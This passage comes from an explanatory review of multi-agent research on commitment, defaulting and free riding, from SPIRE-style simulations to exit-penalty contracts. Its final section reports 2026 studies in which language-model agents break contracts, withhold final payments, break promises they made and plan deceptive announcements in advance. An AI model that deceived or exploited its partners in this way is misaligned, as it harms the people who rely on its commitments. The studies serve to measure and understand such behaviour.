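Two related projects also tested how far agents should consider others. In one, *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, Kalenka and Jennings (1999) simulated agents unloading lorries at a warehouse. Grosz and colleagues summarized the results as showing that a degree of social consciousness tended to improve overall outcomes but sometimes hurt the individual, much as in SPIRE. The agents chose whether to help one another but could not break commitments, so the study does not directly address free riding by defaulting.

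*Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (Hogg and Jennings, 2001) seems at first to contradict the SPIRE results. Hogg and Jennings simulated six agents that each protect one region of a park from fire and can lend each other bulldozers. Each agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of its own expected benefit and the other agents' expected benefit, measured by how much land burns. Selfish agents give others no weight, selfless agents give themselves none, and balanced agents weight the two equally. When all six agents were of the same type, balanced agents lost the least land.

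The researchers then made 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents selfish, so that they would borrow bulldozers but never lend them. Balanced and selfless agents both lost more land as the selfish share grew, but the balanced ones lost less because they did not lend a bulldozer when they could profit from keeping it. Grosz and colleagues cite this as evidence that moderately social agents do better in the presence of selfish ones, unlike their own agents with brownie points. But Hogg and Jennings compare balanced agents with selfless ones. That comparison does not show whether the selfish agents do better than the balanced ones beside them, which is what free riding depends on.

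The fire-fighting agents can also defend themselves by refusing requests, whereas a SPIRE agent has to pay its share of the group cost however often a teammate defaults. But the fire-fighting agents have to estimate how each action affects all the others, which brownie points don't require. In an earlier account of the experiments, *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, Hogg and Jennings considered this feasible for tens of agents but too much computation, in most cases, for hundreds or thousands.

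Hogg and Jennings later let the agents learn from past replies which neighbours were likely to lend, and less land burned. A single learning agent among selfish ones improved only slightly, because the others were unwilling to help it.

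## A simpler decision rule, learning agents and later tests (2002 to 2026)

By 2002, SPIRE had so many interacting settings that its builders found it hard to tell what had caused a particular result. Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002), in *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, replaced it with a model that has only seven settings. Like the research on brownie points, this work was part of a Harvard undergraduate's honors thesis, this one by Sanmay Das. With the smaller model, they could prove a result about how agents decide and study agents that learn when to default instead of following a rule fixed by a designer.

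### The smaller model

The team is now a firm that sells its members' work. In each period, every agent has one assigned task and one outside offer, with no weeks, replacements or rankings. The market values of tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and any value below 0 counts as 0. Offers follow a wider curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so most pay less than the task but a few pay far more.

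Customers pay a reliable firm more, and the firm pays its reliable members more. For a task with market value M, an agent receives

T = M + α × G + β × R

where G is the group's reputation and R is the agent's own. G runs from −0.5, if everyone always defaults, to 0.5, if nobody ever does. R runs from −1 to 0, so it can only reduce pay. In the experiments, α was 2 and β was 0.5. The group's reputation could therefore add or subtract as much as 1, while an agent's own could cost it at most 0.5.

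After each period, the agent's reputation changes:

if it keeps the commitment: new R = γ × old R

if it defaults: new R = γ × old R − (1 − γ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the firm forgives. G moves at the same speed towards 0.5 minus the share of agents that have just defaulted.

### Why a fixed cutoff is enough

The agent again compares its gain now, O − T, with its estimated loss later. By the two formulas, a default leaves its reputation lower by 1 − γ, whatever the reputation was to begin with, so its next task pays β(1 − γ) less. As before, the agent assumes that this loss will last and gives later periods less weight. It doesn't know when the collaboration will end, so its multiplier is always δ / (1 − δ). It defaults when

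O − T > β(1 − γ)δ / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side contains only fixed settings, so an agent that looks one step ahead defaults exactly when the offer beats the task by more than a fixed cutoff. The cutoff is higher if reputation has a larger effect on pay, if a single default changes reputation more, or if the agent gives more weight to later income.

Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. (The paper gives no value for γ, but 0.5 matches the halving of scores in the earlier experiments.) The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 4, or 1. With a task worth 1.2, the agent refuses an offer of 2 and accepts one of 2.5.

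The group's reputation, G, has dropped out of the calculation because the agent uses the current value of G for both options. In effect, the agent treats G as something it cannot change. But a default does lower G, at first by (1 − γ)/n in a group of n agents, and this reduces everyone's pay, including the defaulter's.

An agent with a cutoff doesn't need to know either reputation. It also always loses the same amount from its next default, whereas agents at the bottom of the ranking had nothing left to lose. A bad record still makes defaults somewhat more likely, because it lowers T and so widens the gap between task and offer.

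According to the paper's abstract, a simple rule should do as well as "more complex policies that look ahead", but the proof covers only agents that look one step ahead and requires reputation and pay to change linearly. Under the S-shaped discount policy, the third default in a week cost four times as much as the first, which no single cutoff could reflect.

Looking one step ahead also predicts the loss poorly here, because the firm gradually forgives a default. In the numerical case, a default lowers the agent's pay by 0.25 in the next period and by half as much in each period after that, for a total of 0.5. The agent counts this as a loss of 1. An agent's total loss through its own reputation never exceeds β, whatever the value of γ.

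### The best cutoff for the team and for the agent

Das and colleagues first gave all the agents in a team the same cutoff, between 0 and 4.5, and ran each team for 1,000 periods. As the cutoff rose, agents defaulted less often and group task income approached that of a team that never defaults. Individual income peaked at a cutoff of about 2. The researchers took this as confirmation, in a different model, that a moderate level of social consciousness is often best. The settings make such a peak likely because some offers are worth far more than the damage a default does.

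One can also estimate where the peak should be. Over time, a single default takes a total of 1/n off the group's reputation. This lowers each of the n agents' pay by up to α/n, or up to 2 for the whole group, and the defaulter loses up to 0.5 more through its own reputation. The actual losses are a little smaller, since agents lose pay only in periods when they do their tasks. A default therefore benefits the group only if the offer pays at least roughly 2 more than the task. But in a group of 40, the defaulter loses at most about 0.55, so the best cutoff for an individual is far lower than the group's.

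The free-rider problem appears again in mixed teams of 40. Agents with a cutoff of 1 earned more than reliable agents, whose cutoff was 4.5, in every mix, although a team of only reliable agents did somewhat better than a team with none. Both types earned more as the share of reliable agents grew. A single agent with a cutoff of 1 among 39 reliable ones earned about 2.41 per period, roughly 15% more than the 2.08 or so that each member of a team that never defaults would earn under the model's settings. Grosz and colleagues had argued that free riders gain very little. That argument looks weaker here, though these two types of agent differ much more than the ones they had mixed.

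### Agents that learn

Designers rarely know an agent's future teammates or environment, so Das and colleagues built an agent that learns the cost of defaulting from its own income. It keeps running estimates of its total income over the five periods after a default and over the five periods after keeping a commitment, and uses the difference between them as its cutoff. It occasionally goes against its estimates, less often as time passes, so that it keeps learning about both options.

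They first put one learner among agents with fixed cutoffs and compared its income with the most that an agent with a fixed cutoff of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 could earn in its place. The last column gives the learner's defaults as a share of its opportunities, meaning offers that paid more than the task.

| Group size | Cutoff of the others | Best fixed cutoff | Income with best cutoff | Learner's income | Learner's defaults |
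|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 84% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 81% |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 67% |

The lone learner came within 0.02 of the best fixed cutoff every time. Ten learners together did badly, earning 1.98 each. They defaulted on 87% of opportunities if they learned at a constant rate and on 98% if their learning slowed over time. Two learners together earned 2.14 each and defaulted on 69%. The authors think the larger group probably did worse because its members' estimates varied too much for them to settle on a better rate of defaults.

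The numbers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the learners had roughly found what was in their own interest. A lone learner in a group of ten defaulted on 81% to 84% of its opportunities, which was close to the best it could do for itself. Ten learners defaulted at nearly the same rate, 87%, but each also suffered from the defaults of nine others. Ten agents that take every better offer earn 1.99 each (first row of the table), so learning gained the group nothing. In a group of two, each agent bears half of the damage it does to the group's reputation, and it defaults less. In another experiment, five agents that started learning at different times fell in between, with incomes of 2.05 to 2.08 and defaults on 77% to 79% of opportunities. If this explanation is right, more accurate learning would not have helped the group.

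### A fee for defaulting

Das and colleagues also suggested that the group abolish individual reputation and charge a flat fee of about 2 for each default. Agents would then default only for offers worth over 2 more than the task, which is the best cutoff for the group, and free riders would have no advantage. Offers in this model vary so widely that some would still be worth the fee, although Grosz and colleagues had expected that charging defaulters the full group cost would practically end defaults.

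The authors say the drawback is that a fee limits creative agents' ability to find better solutions, particularly if the environment changes. The fee could also become wrong. If customers began to care twice as much about reliability, a default would do about twice the damage, and agents paying a fee of 2 would default too often until someone raised the fee.

Sandholm and Lesser (2001) had already analysed contracts with exit penalties in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. Either of two self-interested agents can leave such a contract at any time by paying the other a preset penalty. The size of the penalty determines the level of commitment, from none when there is no penalty to full when it is very high. The alternative, a contract that specifies what happens after each possible future event, becomes unwieldy when many events matter, and an agent that alone observes an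 event may lie about it.

Exit penalties create a different problem. Suppose a supplier has agreed to do a job for 100, either side must pay the other 20 to leave, and the supplier receives an outside offer of 130. If the supplier leaves, it gets 110. If the customer leaves first, the supplier collects 20 and takes the offer, for 150. The supplier therefore does better to wait if it thinks the chance of the customer leaving first is more than one in five. Both sides may wait, and so keep a contract that both would be better off leaving. Sandholm and Lesser proved that the option to leave can still increase both sides' expected income, and can allow deals that the parties would reject if they were binding.

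This need not conflict with the simulations by Teague and Sonenberg, in which penalties deterred agents from committing to joint work, because the two studies compare penalties with different alternatives. A penalty makes committing safer than it would be under a contract that nobody can leave, but riskier than it would be if agents could leave without paying and lose only brownie points. The model with the default fee could not show either effect because its agents cannot refuse tasks the firm assigns. If they could, the fee might lead them to turn down team work.

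### People in the group

Some of Grosz's later research returned to groups that share a goal. In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* (2006), Grosz and Hunsberger added to the theory of SharedPlans a requirement that members may change their shared intentions only in line with a group decision. If two people plan to make dinner together, one cannot decide alone that it will be at Martha's house. The requirement does not cover an agent's intention to do a task the group has assigned to it alone, which is the kind of intention a SPIRE agent drops when it defaults.

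Grosz also worked on groups that include people. One testbed for such research was Colored Trails, a family of games in which players trade the coloured chips they need to cross a board. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, report that people's altruism and selfishness affected which offers they accepted. Agents that took these traits into account did better than agents that used game theory's equilibrium strategies. In another study they describe, people trusted computer agents as much as other people in negotiations but treated them less fairly. SPIRE does not model this difference, since its agents do not distinguish between kinds of teammate.

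Gal and Grosz argue that people will trust an agent only if its choices make sense to them, and that developers must reveal any deceptive strategies it uses. They also repeat a lesson from early research on teamwork, that designers must explicitly build agents to collaborate because they cannot patch on the necessary abilities later. Brownie points are arguably such a patch, since they add a second term to a rule for maximising income.

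### Language-model agents

Several experiments from 2026 gave language-model agents choices that resemble those in SPIRE. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) includes the choice closest to a default. A customer and a supplier carry out a contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The researchers told the models to maximise their own utility and paired them with a programmed partner that complies until the model breaks the contract. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. It earned 366, compared with 344 for a customer programmed to comply. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract in 16% to 42% of games, and two of them earned more than a compliant supplier.

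These final-payment breaches resemble the surge of defaults in SPIRE when agents knew the end date. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that the partners would deal with each other repeatedly, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but also reduced the models' earnings. Unlike SPIRE, the set-up has only two parties, no outside offers and no cost shared by a team.

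In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in one-shot games with groups of three to five. In one game, diners split a bill equally, much as SPIRE's agents split group costs. With five diners, someone who orders the expensive dish adds 6 to the bill but pays only 1.20 of that, and gets 5 more in enjoyment. The researchers assigned each model a public promise and then let it act privately. Across all the games, the models broke 56.6% of promises. They took 38.4% of the chances to profit at the group's expense and 72.9% of the chances to profit without harming the group. The models had not chosen their promises and nothing deterred them from defaulting, so the fairest comparison is with SPIRE agents under no social-commitment policy, who also defaulted most of the time.

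In most cases, the models' written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports a different pattern in repeated games, where models wrote a private plan before announcing what they would do. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken promises were already in the plan. Asking models for a plan may explain part of the difference.

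In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users but share a resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent run jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. As in SPIRE, the group did worse when agents acted for separate interests, but these agents had no commitments to break, and the main problem was inaction rather than selfishness. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. SPIRE's teams cannot fail in this way because its scheduler assigns all the work centrally. In groups of four and eight, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised results above those of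 the single agent.

Teams can also fail when their members have no private interests. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. They compared a lone agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the lone agent with Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models.

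The teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm and try to fix it, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The agents were not weighing an outside offer against the team's work, so a social-commitment policy that works through pay would have had no such choice to influence. The teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote a safety specification first, which brought them back to about the level of a lone agent. The same combination was the most reliable on a second task, a news recommender, but there the agents' testing and fixing explained the gap less clearly.
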